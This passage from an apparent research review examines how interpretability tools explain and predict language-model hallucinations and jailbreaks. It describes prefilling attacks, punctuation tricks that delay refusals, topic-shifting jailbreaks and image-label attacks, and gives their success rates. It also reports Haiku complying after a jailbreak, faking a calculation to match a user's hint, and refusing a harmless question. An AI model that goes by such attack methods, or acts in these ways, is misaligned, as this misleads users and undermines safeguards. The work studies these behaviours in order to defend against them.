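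Most of these results agree with the circuit. The chess result also shows that a model's confidence can be a poor measure of its knowledge. Batkin does not exist, so the model had nothing to base an answer on, yet it gave "chess" a probability of 88% as its first word once the researchers had removed the obstacle to answering.

### Josh Batson and Andrej Karpathy

The Batkin hallucination occurred only when the researchers intervened on the model. To study one that happens naturally, they asked Haiku to name a paper by a particular author, a kind of question that models often answer by inventing things.

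The researchers first asked Haiku about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors. Haiku replied that it was sorry but could not confidently name a paper of his. The graph resembled the one for Batkin. The "can't answer" features were active, with input from the assistant features and from two features that seem to represent unknown names. None of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active. The researchers then raised the known-answer features. At a strength of 5×, Haiku replied that Batson had written several papers but that it could not cite a title. At 15×, it described him as an American author known for a work called "The Batson Principle", about ethical decisions in business.

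When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active and inhibited the unfamiliar-name and "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-entity and known-answer features strongly enough, the inhibited features became more active and Haiku declined to name a paper without more context.

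So Haiku seems to have answered because it recognised Karpathy's name. The known-answer features probably respond to the kinds of question and name for which the model usually has an answer, which makes them a good guide for Jordan's sport but a poor one for Karpathy's papers. If they tracked whether the model has the specific answer, they should have been inactive for the question about Karpathy's papers.

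Weak recognition does not always lead to an answer. On the Batkin prompt, the known-answer features were at 28% of their level on the Jordan prompt, and Haiku still declined. Whether the model answers must depend on the balance between recognition and whatever pushes it to decline.

### A toy threshold model

We can make this balance explicit with a simple model. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose that the drive to decline is a sum:

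drive to decline = default drive + unfamiliarity − recognition

The model declines if the total is above 3 and answers otherwise. The default drive is always 4 because the "can't answer" features get input from any conversation.

| Question | Default drive | Unfamiliarity | Recognition | Total | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Declines |
| Jordan's sport | 4 | 0 | 8 | −4 | Answers |
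| A paper by Batson | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | Declines |
| A paper by Karpathy | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Answers |

Karpathy's recognition score is much lower than Jordan's and only one point above Batkin's. It is still enough to keep the model from declining because his name is less unfamiliar than Batkin's, so less recognition is needed. If we set his recognition to zero, the total rises to 5 and the model declines, as Haiku did when the researchers suppressed the corresponding features.

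The sum does not depend on whether the model can recall a paper by Karpathy. Once the sum falls below the threshold, the model has to produce a title, and it produces the one most strongly associated with the prompt. For example, if the ImageNet paper has an association of 6, because it is famous and belongs to the right field, and a paper that Karpathy did write has an association of 5, the model names the ImageNet paper.

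The guess also sounds confident. Karpathy's total of 2 is just under the threshold and Jordan's −4 is far below it, but both produce an unhedged answer, because the threshold determines only whether the model answers, not how it words the answer. The toy model is too simple here, since Haiku can hedge, as it did about Batson at the lower intervention strength.

### What did not fit

The last row of the intervention table is a problem for the circuit. If unfamiliarity adds to the drive to decline, enough of it should make the model decline a question about anyone. In the toy model, raising Jordan's unfamiliarity from 0 to 8 brings the total to 4, and it refuses. In the experiment, the researchers raised the unfamiliar-name features to 20 times, and Haiku still answered "Basketball" with 99% probability. The "can't answer" features hardly changed. The researchers report that they could not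 get a refusal this way before the intervention broke the model.

Yet suppressing the same features on the Batkin prompt removed the refusal. The features therefore seem to contribute to refusals when a name is unknown, but they don't seem to be enough to cause one when the name is known. Recognising a name may block the path from unfamiliar names to "can't answer", in which case the effect is not simple subtraction. Or the features may be mislabelled, since they fire on last names in general and may do something other than register unfamiliarity. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

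The strength of the interventions is a wider concern. Lindsey and colleagues had to push features far beyond their activity on the original prompts to get interesting effects, and they conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism. If known-answer features at a fraction of their activity on the Jordan prompt can make the model hallucinate on the Karpathy prompt, it is odd that changing the reply about Jordan or Batkin takes 5 to 20 times the usual activity. Other parts of the model probably do some of the same work and compensate when one group of features changes.

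*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 2 2B on a larger set of names. The study asked the chat model questions about real and invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, an invented country. From the fifth layer onward, a simple classifier could use the model's activations to separate the two groups perfectly. One autoencoder feature in layer 22 fired on 88% of the invented entities and on none of the real ones. But amplifying this feature by a factor of up to 50 did not change how often the model declined to answer.

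Galeone and colleagues also computed a direction from the average difference in activations between invented and real entities. It too separated the groups perfectly, but adding it to the model's activations made refusals rarer. They had more success producing refusals with a direction built from the words that typically open a refusal, which was almost perpendicular to the directions that detected invented names. The model's activations can therefore clearly indicate that a name is invented without this information controlling its reply.

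This seems to conflict with Ferrando and colleagues, who got almost complete refusal by steering with an unknown-entity feature in the same model. Their feature was in the middle layers, before the attention heads in layers 18 and 20 that retrieve facts about the name. A feature in layer 22 comes after those heads and may be too late to affect them. The two teams also measured steering strength differently, one by the length of the added vector and the other as a multiple of the feature's own activity. Neither team tested whether these differences explain the results, but the conflict means that a feature's label is a poor guide to what steering it will do.

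### Deciding to answer and choosing the answer

Haiku failed twice in the Karpathy reply, by answering when it should have declined and by giving a wrong answer. The circuit explains why it answered but not why it chose the ImageNet paper. Lindsey and colleagues can only suggest, reasonably, that the model made a plausible guess from what it knew about Karpathy's field.

Haiku evidently had information about Karpathy beyond his name, including that he works on deep learning. In one recorded reply, it gave a wrong answer first, but then stated that others had written the ImageNet paper and correctly named "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy co-wrote. Anthropic's summary for general readers describes such misfires as cases in which Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, which is too strong for this example. Haiku could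 have avoided the error by declining to answer or by choosing better among the titles it had learned.

The strongest evidence for treating these failures separately comes from a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked it 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. Kazei found a direction in the model's activations, just before the first word of the reply, that distinguished questions it was about to decline from those it was about to get wrong. Kazei then pushed the activations along or against this direction, using 30 questions of each kind.

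When Kazei pushed against the direction on questions the model had declined, 77% of the replies became wrong answers, so refusal had not been suppressing correct ones. The same push on questions the model had answered correctly left 93% of the answers correct. Changing how readily the model declined therefore had little effect on the facts it could produce.

Pushing the model towards refusal often changed only the opening of its reply. On questions the model had answered wrongly, a strong push made 97% of replies open with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of", but only 30% turned into actual refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer. Forcing it to begin with those words, without changing its activations, had about the same effect. A method that controls only the opening of a reply will therefore fail to prevent many hallucinations.

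Kazei's results also limit how far the Haiku circuit applies. All 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, Kazei found several associated with refusal and none that marked an invented answer. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and something has to switch refusal on, which is the reverse of Haiku. The missing feature is weak evidence, because the dictionary captured only about half of the variation in the model's activations, but the pattern of refusals also supports this conclusion.

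Kazei groups Gemma 2 with Haiku as a model that declines by default. That grouping is doubtful, because Galeone and colleagues found that the 2B chat model made up answers about roughly 70% of their invented entities before any intervention. By contrast, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suspects that the default depends on how developers fine-tune a model after pretraining. Before using the Haiku circuit to explain another model's hallucinations, a researcher would therefore need to check that the other model also declines by default.

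## Did either account foretell a failure nobody had yet seen?

The jailbreak account produced one such prediction, and the hallucination account none. Lindsey and colleagues reasoned that if the end of a sentence helps Haiku start refusing, a reply without punctuation should delay the refusal. They added a request for no punctuation to the word puzzle and report that this made the jailbreak "somewhat more effective". This is a grade 3 prediction, meaning one of failure on a newly written input, but the published evidence is a single exchange.

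### The reply without punctuation

In that exchange, Haiku ran its instructions together in one long sentence and never refused. With the original prompt, it had refused after finishing its sentence of instructions. The researchers expected this difference, but they don't say how many times they ran either prompt or how often Haiku refused. They also don't report the same test on other jailbreaks or other models. A reply that occurs in only 5% of runs will turn up if someone samples enough of them, so one exchange is very weak evidence of how often Haiku refuses.

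The added request removed full stops, but it also made the prompt longer and gave the model another formatting rule to follow. Swapping one harmless word of the puzzle had already made the model refuse earlier, though nothing in the circuit suggested it would, so an edit that delays the refusal might also work for some unrelated reason.

A better test would include a third prompt with a formatting rule that leaves the full stops in place, such as a request for capital letters. Suppose Haiku refused in 80 of 100 runs with the original prompt, 80 of 100 with capital letters, and 60 of 100 without punctuation. The 20-point gap would have a standard error of about 6 points, so neither chance nor the mere presence of a formatting rule would be a likely explanation.

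The idea also came only partly from the graph. The graph identified features worth testing, but the prediction came from a separate experiment in which the researchers let attention change. The full stop's effect on whether Haiku refuses at all appeared only in that experiment. The researchers would have expected a more direct refusal instead of a later one if they had relied on the graph alone.

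### Hallucinations that the researchers caused or already knew about

Several predictions followed from the hallucination account before the relevant tests. If known-answer features suppress the "can't answer" features, then raising the known-answer features should make Haiku invent a sport for the fictional Michael Batkin. Haiku said that Batkin plays chess, which nobody had seen it say before, but only because the researchers had edited its activations. This result is grade 2. It doesn't identify any question that an ordinary user could ask and get a false answer to.

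The Karpathy case is harder to grade. Lindsey and colleagues had already seen Haiku credit him with a paper he didn't write. From the prompts about Batkin, Jordan and Batson, they guessed that known-answer features would be active on this prompt too, and then found that several were. That guess could have been wrong, so it is better evidence than an explanation fitted to a finished graph. But it was a guess about the model's internal state, made after the wrong answer was known, so as a prediction of behaviour it is grade 1. In a grade 2 test that followed, suppressing the features led to a refusal.

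The researchers could have tried to reach grade 3 by measuring the same features on other authors' names, writing down which ones they expected Haiku to invent papers for, and only then asking it. The paper describes no such test.

### Changing the suggested answer

A different case study in the same paper did predict errors on new inputs. It concerns chain-of-thought reasoning, the working a model writes out before its answer. The researchers asked Haiku to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5. Haiku can't compute that cosine directly. The prompt also said the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4.

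Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated it, but the true value is about 0.755 with the angle in radians. In the graph, features for the user's suggested answer, 4, combined with features for the coming multiplication by 5 to produce 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. So the model appears to have worked backwards from the user's answer. In a comparison problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Haiku finding the square root of 64 without using the hint.

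If these graphs are right, changing the suggested answer should change the working in the cosine problem but not in the square-root problem. Lindsey and colleagues varied the suggestion in both. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested. In the square-root problem, Haiku always computed the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer, though its reasoning sometimes included second-guessing.

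This is a cleaner grade 3 result than the punctuation test because the inputs were new, the expected error was specific, and the comparison problem behaved differently, as predicted. It is still narrow, because the new inputs were the same two questions with different numbers in the hint, and someone who knew only that Haiku can do easy square roots but not large cosines might have made the same prediction. The researchers say they chose these prompts with a clear guess about the result. Their graphs also don't explain why the model attends to the hint, so they are little help in predicting which other questions would have this effect.

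### A harmless question that Haiku refused

The best example of a graph revealing an unexpected failure came a month later, in Anthropic's April 2025 update. The researchers correctly inferred from the graph for the prompt with the spaced-out name that Haiku would also refuse the harmless question about detection. They had not suspected this kind of failure, and Haiku's earlier replies had given them no reason to.

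This is grade 3, and the word puzzle provides a contrast because Haiku answered the same question there. But the failure was an excessive refusal rather than a jailbreak, and the new graph was useful because its prediction contradicted the published account of why Haiku refuses.

The inference also depended on how the researchers had labelled the features. Some of the example texts published with the graph made certain features look specific to making the object, so an outsider with only those examples could reasonably have made the opposite prediction, that changing the verb would matter. The team had labelled the features from a different, internal set of examples. When they wrote more varied prompts to check, one of these features also fired on usernames, computer code and a question about slang.

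| Claim made before the test | How the researchers tested it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Raising known-answer features will make Haiku invent a sport for Batkin | Edited activations on the same prompt | 2 |
| Known-answer features are active when Haiku invents a paper by Karpathy | Inspected a known error, then suppressed the features | 1, then 2 |
| A different hint will change the working in the cosine problem but not in the square-root problem | Ran new versions of both prompts | 3 |
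| Removing punctuation will delay the refusal | Ran a new prompt and published one exchange | 3, weakly supported |
| Asking how to detect the object will still produce a refusal | Ran new prompts, including a contrasting case | 3, for excessive refusal |

Lindsey and colleagues did not preregister their hypotheses, so the table follows the order in which they report each claim and test. Nothing in the table reaches grade 4, which would require ranking many unseen prompts by risk.

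### The same weakness, found without graphs

Nine months before the Haiku study, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. They called this shallow safety alignment. If a model gets past those tokens without refusing, it will probably carry on, much as Haiku did after spelling out the name.

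The argument rests on how the probability of a reply breaks down:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(rest of the reply, given that opening)

Suppose a model begins a harmful answer one time in a thousand but finishes it 90% of the time. It gives a complete harmful answer only 0.09% of the time, so it looks very safe in ordinary testing. If an attacker can supply the opening, the relevant figure is 90%. Training can lower the overall rate only by making the model begin harmful answers less often, without making it less likely to finish them.

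Qi and colleagues give two reasons to expect that it does. People who write example replies for training rarely write one that starts to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback on its own replies, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful openings it could learn to recover from.

To test this, they used 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the replies. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusals. They then forced the base version of the model, which had received no safety training, to begin its replies with a stock refusal. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. So a model can look safe even if its training has taught it little more than to begin its replies with a refusal.

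They also compared the safety-trained and base models token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL = sum over possible next tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the trained model's probability for a token and q is the base model's. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the trained model gives them 90% and 10% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.76. If the trained model gives them 50% and 50% and the base model gives them 45% and 55%, it is about 0.005. When Qi and colleagues fed both models the text of harmful answers, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. By the middle of a harmful answer, safety training had made little difference to the model's predictions for the next token.

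That led to a prediction about prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful reply 42.1% of the time when the attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens.

Anyone who had read this earlier paper could have predicted in 2025 that a prompt that gets Haiku to start answering will often get it to continue. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance to prefilling. The earlier paper doesn't explain why the puzzle gets Haiku to start, or predict that Haiku will go back to refusing after a full stop. The graphs and interventions provide evidence on both points. But the transcript already shows Haiku switching to a refusal at the beginning of a sentence, and that alone might have led a careful reader to try removing the punctuation.

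Lindsey and colleagues would reply that finding the right hypothesis is usually the hard part, and that simpler tools can often test it afterwards. They believe their graphs revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, though they call this judgment subjective. They also say that, when the method works, a trained user can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and see the overall picture in an hour or two. The graphs may therefore speed up the search for failures even when they aren't strictly necessary. Researchers could test this by giving one group the graphs and another only the transcripts, then comparing how many new failures each predicts.

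### Teaching a model to stop partway

The shallow-alignment argument also suggests a remedy. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse from the start. Otherwise, the response began with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and the model learned to refuse from there. The resulting text is incoherent, which is one reason such examples don't arise in normal training.

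| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling with 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling with 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding a string of characters optimised by computer | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the settings for random sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The bottom two rows are more informative because the training examples did not imitate those attacks. The model still became safer against them, as we would expect if they also work by getting past the opening of the response. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

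A further experiment tested the same idea by trying to make the model resist harmful fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the researchers penalised changes to the model's probabilities, with by far the strongest penalties on the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 4.6%. These are quantitative predictions about behaviour under new conditions, based on observing output probabilities.

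Recovery training has limits. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled replies with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text. After 500 tokens, a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B trained to refuse in mid-answer refused only 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time, but the researchers conclude that the training merely moves the point of failure deeper into the reply. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger Anthropic model, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The researchers counted only refusals that appeared within the next 50 tokens, so a model that recovered later would count as having failed.

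Later methods try to extend the effect. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) adds to Qi and colleagues' recipe by sometimes removing an internal direction associated with refusal during training, so the model must learn to refuse without it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text at each position. Across three models, average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0 with its staged method and 3.3 with a standard method that trains on preferred and rejected replies. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes searching for the point in a reply where the model is most inclined to continue a harmful answer, then training it to refuse from there.

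### Sentence boundaries in other models

Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether punctuation generally helps a jailbroken model correct itself. Some later work makes this more plausible. In August 2025, heise online's *Grammatical errors make prompt injections more likely* reported that security researchers at Palo Alto Networks had found models easier to manipulate when prompts are long, ungrammatical and lack full stops. Kim, Park and Choi's *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models* describes cases in which a refusal concept is active inside the model but an unfinished sentence prevents it from taking effect, much as Lindsey and colleagues suspected in Haiku.

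Evidence from other models' activations supports this. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the smallest changes to a model's activations that would turn a successful jailbreak into a refusal. In the middle layers of Llama and Gemma models, the most useful places to make those changes shifted towards punctuation. Part of this shift comes from the study's definition of punctuation, which included all the formatting tokens after the user's instruction. But the study also found that ordinary punctuation within the instruction could carry the refusal signal.

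Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that some boundaries matter more than others. When they inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply, Claude Sonnet 4 resumed refusing more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. In open models, a probe could tell from those tokens whether the reply was harmful with over 99.5% accuracy. A plain line break carried a weaker signal. By the standard used here, the probe detects a failure already under way rather than predicting one, but the results support the idea that a model can detect harm mid-answer and act on it only at certain points.

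All of this supports the punctuation prediction only indirectly, because the news report and the work on minimal changes are about punctuation in the user's prompt, while the original claim was about full stops in the model's own reply.

### Two precedents from vision models

Researchers have used explanations of image classifiers to find new failures, with better evidence than the Haiku study offers. In the earlier example, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues ran a million images through InceptionV1, a network that sorts pictures into categories, and recorded its activations at one random spot in each image. They placed similar activations close together on a flat map, averaged those in each small region, and generated a picture of what each average represented. They also estimated which category the activations in each region most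 supported.

To compare two categories, the researchers plotted which regions favoured one over the other. One region that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like a baseball. Apparently the network used the same detector for red stitching and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. This suggested that adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale would make the network label it a shark. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

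They then tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each. About two in five images changed to the predicted category, or about half if the researchers could choose the best corner and size for each patch. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check whether covering part of the picture was enough to cause the error. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* presents such discoveries as a way for people to find problems they hadn't anticipated.

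This is a solid grade 3 result, though Carter and colleagues acknowledge some limits. Some pairs of categories yielded no working patch, they tested only one network, and patches designed by an optimisation program are far more reliable than theirs. The atlas was valuable because it showed them a kind of error they had not known to look for.

Two years later, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Many of its neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. If reading a word activates the same neuron as seeing the object, a written label might override the picture. The researchers wrote wrong labels on household objects, and the model often believed the label. They then tested the idea on 1,000 images for each target category by overlaying text in eight fixed places:

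| Text added | Predicted category | Success rate | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4% | Inspecting neurons |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2% | Searching category names |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | Inspecting neurons |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% | Inspecting neurons |

The last column helps show what the explanation contributed. An automated search through category names found several effective attacks without any insight into the neurons, but it would never have tried "meow" or a row of dollar signs. The researchers found the dollar signs because a neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to that string, as OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* explains. The general idea of attacking CLIP with text owed less to the neurons. According to the contributions list in Goh and colleagues' article, Alec Radford first noticed that CLIP was learning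 to read, and he proposed text attacks after the team found that it used text to classify images.

Both vision studies produced explanations that identified something a person could add to an input and the specific error that would follow. The atlas drew on a million images, so a link between baseballs and sharks was unlikely to be a quirk of one photograph, whereas each Haiku graph covers one prompt. It is also easy to count a classifier's errors over a thousand images, because it picks from a fixed list. Judging a thousand replies from a language model takes more work, but Qi and colleagues did it with an automated judge, and the punctuation prediction is simple enough to test the same way.

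## Can internal measurements tell which jailbreaks will succeed?

Internal measurements can often predict which jailbreaks will succeed when the attack method is familiar, but they are much less reliable when it is new. This evidence comes from probes rather than attribution graphs. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tried to use graphs for the same purpose in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, but only four of the 30 attacks in their main experiment succeeded. Both the probe and graph studies aim for grade 4, ranking unseen inputs of a familiar kind by risk. The probe studies also include a grade 5 test on attack methods absent from the training data.

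### Comparing two graphs

Wagle and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B-chat, an older Meta model trained to refuse harmful requests. They wrote 30 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was harmless, such as a request for a cake recipe, and the other was an attempted jailbreak. They built an attribution graph for each prompt from transcoder features in the first six of the model's 32 layers, then matched features in one graph with similar features in the other. From each pair of graphs they computed four measures and checked how well each one correlated with the attack's success:

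| Measure | Definition | Correlation with success | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph deviation | 1 − (2 × matched features ÷ all features in the two graphs) | 0.210 | 0.264 |
| Safety suppression | Number of features whose activation falls by more than half on the attack prompt | −0.127 | 0.503 |
| Attack emergence | Number of features active on the attack prompt with no match in the harmless graph | 0.163 | 0.389 |
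| Path rerouting | Average relative change in the 20 strongest paths of the harmless graph | 0.461 | 0.010 |

The strength of a path is the product of the edges along it, and its relative change is:

|strength on attack prompt − strength on harmless prompt| ÷ strength on harmless prompt

Suppose a path has edges of 2, 0.5 and 3 on the harmless prompt, giving it a strength of 3. If the first edge falls to 1 on the attack prompt, the strength falls to 1.5 and the relative change is 0.5. A second path that grows from 2 to 5 has a relative change of 1.5. If these were the only two paths, path rerouting would be 1.0. Despite its name, the measure shows how much the original paths gained or lost strength, not whether the model took a different path.

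Path rerouting was the only measure with a significant correlation. Its p-value of 0.010 means that a correlation at least this strong would appear in about one study in 100 if there were no real link. Because the researchers tested four measures, a standard correction lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.0125, and the p-value is still just below it. Wagle and colleagues also mistakenly state that rerouting is the only measure whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Their published intervals for graph deviation (0.010 to 0.483) and safety suppression (−0.227 to −0.003) exclude it too.

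### A cut-off chosen afterwards

The overall correlation comes mostly from one type of attack. Sixteen of the 30 prompts were direct attempts, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions or to play a character without rules, and the model refused all of them. Ten were topic-shifting attacks, which start with a harmless subject and move through a related idea to a harmful request. Three of these ten succeeded, and the correlation between rerouting and success within this group was 0.865 (p = 0.001).

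The fourth success had a similar structure, but a keyword rule had classed it as "other". When the researchers added it to the ten, the four successes had rerouting scores from 0.88 to 1.49, and the seven failures scored 0.67 or less. A cut-off of 0.8 separates the successes from the failures in all eleven cases. If rerouting were unrelated to success, the four successes would have the four highest scores by chance once in 330 times.

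That calculation is not strong evidence, because the researchers chose the group, the extra case and the cut-off after seeing which attacks worked. They say the pattern needs replication. The cut-off also fails on the other 19 attacks, all of which the model refused. The published mean and standard deviation for all 30 pairs are possible only if at least one of those 19 scored above 0.8. Anyone using the cut-off would first have to know whether an attack was topic-shifting.

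Wagle and colleagues then ran the same analysis on 500 more pairs, in which 42 attacks succeeded. Rerouting was exactly zero for every pair, so it could not rank any attack above another, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

The researchers explain that the harmless and harmful prompts in these pairs were about unrelated subjects, so their graphs had almost no features in common. Their calculation covers only paths found in both graphs and returns zero when there are none. A path that vanished would have a relative change of 1 under the published formula. The pairs with the most different graphs therefore scored zero, which should mean no change.

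They treat this as a limit on where the method applies, which is fair, since an undefined measurement isn't evidence against the original correlation. But the correlation still has no successful test on new data. The explanation may also be incomplete. One of the original 30 pairs matched a question about photosynthesis with an instruction to ignore training, and it had a rerouting score of 0.46 even though the two prompts have almost nothing in common. The method is also hard to apply in practice. A real user sends only one prompt, so someone would have to choose a harmless prompt to compare it with, and the score depends heavily on that choice.

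### Problems with the pairs and the graphs

The choice of harmless prompts undermines the comparison even for the original 30 pairs. Safety features should be inactive when someone asks for a cake recipe, so they can't become weaker on the attack prompt. The "safety suppression" measure mostly counts the loss of features for the harmless topic. In one case study, Wagle and colleagues attribute the lost features to recipe writing. Yet they cite the weak correlation for this measure as evidence that jailbreaks bypass safety features instead of suppressing them. To test that idea, they would need to compare a plain harmful request with a disguised version of the same request.

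The researchers also judged success from only ten tokens of output. One of the four replies they counted as successful opened with the model describing itself as responsible and ethical, which sounds more like the start of a refusal. They report that longer replies went on to give technical content. But ten tokens are too few to catch a delayed refusal like Haiku's, so they would count such a reply as a success. They could also count a reply as a failure if it opened with an apology and then helped. With only four successes, changing one label could change the correlation substantially.

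The graphs' edges connect features only at the same token position, so they leave out the movement of information between tokens. The Haiku jailbreak seemed to result from a failure in that movement, so a graph of this kind couldn't have shown the cause.

Some of the transcoders were also poor. According to the paper's text, they explain over 98% of the variance in every layer, but its table gives 21% for layer 3 and 44% for layer 5, both of which are in the main analysis. When the researchers extended the graphs to 16 layers, the correlation between rerouting and success fell to 0.213 (p = 0.258), and rerouting scores for the same pairs were almost uncorrelated between the two analyses (−0.059). The researchers attribute this to low-quality transcoders in the added layers, which may be part of the reason, but the worst transcoder is in one of the original six layers.

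Finally, they tried to stop the four successful attacks by removing the three features that had become most active in each, but the model still didn't refuse in any of the four cases. Those features made up only about 15% of the new activity, so the attacks may have depended on many features at once, as the researchers suggest, although the researchers may equally have removed the wrong three.

The abstract refers to experiments on multiple models and to interventions that improve robustness, but the attack experiments used one model and no intervention worked. The correlation among topic-shifting attacks has so far been found in only eleven prompts, and is worth replicating with full-length replies and a cut-off fixed in advance.

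### Thirty-five methods of attack

A much larger study, *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025), used probes. It assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and ran them on five open-weight models. On Ministral 8B, which had no specific safety training, the median method worked 26% of the time and the best worked more than 90% of the time. On Llama 3.2 3B, the median method worked 2% of the time and the best worked 14% of the time.

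The probes read the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers, so they predict success before the model has written anything. The simplest one is linear:

probability of success = sigmoid(w · x + b)

Here x is the vector of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and the sigmoid function maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The other two probes were a small neural network with eight hidden units and a small transformer, both of which can detect combinations of activations that a weighted sum would miss. An automated judge decided which replies were harmful. Kirch and colleagues trained the probes on equal numbers of successful and failed jailbreaks, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

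When the same methods appeared in the training and test sets, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on every model and over 80% on three of them. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods, left each one out of training in turn, and tested the probe on it:

| Model | Accuracy on known methods | Left-out methods, linear probe | Left-out methods, transformer probe | Left-out methods, neural network probe |
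|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | At least 70% | 47% | 61% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Over 80% | 62% | 56% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Over 80% | 64% | 62% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | Over 80% | 79% | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | At least 70% | 41% | 48% | 51% |

These are averages, and some left-out methods were much easier to predict than others. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the linear probe exceeded 80% accuracy in about a third of its tests. Ministral is the only model on which the probes usually worked for a new method. On the other models, a safety team relying on the probes would get little warning of a new jailbreak method.

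Even the results on known methods may partly reflect differences in how often each method works. Some methods succeed far more often than others, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising the method and predicting its usual result, without detecting anything about why a given prompt works. Such a probe would also fail on new methods, because its training data would not include their success rates. It would be useful to compare the probe with a simple table of each method's past success rate. If the table predicted success as well as the probe, there would be no need to look inside the model.

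Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. Their results support this, but accuracy can understate how well a probe transfers to a new method. Suppose a new method raises the scores of all 300 prompts above the probe's threshold, so the probe predicts 300 successes. If 35% succeed, its accuracy is 35%. Yet every success might have scored higher than every failure, in which case the AUROC would be 1.0 and raising the threshold would correct the errors. Low accuracy on a new method therefore shows that the probe is unreliable as it stands, but doesn't prove that the new method has nothing in common with the old ones. Kirch and colleagues accept that there may be universal features their probes failed to capture.

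They also tested whether what the non-linear probes had learned affects behaviour. When they used the neural network probe to push activations towards refusal, average compliance with 100 harmful requests fell from 21.0% to 4.8%, compared with 11.8% for models fine-tuned on the same data. This shows a causal effect, but the requests used no jailbreak method.

These results don't show how common delayed refusal is. The judge counted a reply as harmful if it fulfilled the request, even with caveats, so a reply that helped and then refused could be put in the same category as one that never refused. The word puzzle used on Haiku is also very different from asking a model to play a character, so one circuit probably doesn't explain both.

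### When the model still detects harm

In one jailbreak, Haiku's harmful-request features were mostly inactive when it began to comply, but other jailbreaks seem to work even though the model's activations still indicate harm.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) compares plain harmful requests that a model refused with disguised versions of those requests that it answered. The graph study did not make this comparison. The researchers found 378 such pairs for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 176 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from roughly 10,000 attacks. They then measured how much each attention head contributed to a direction in the model's activations associated with refusal.

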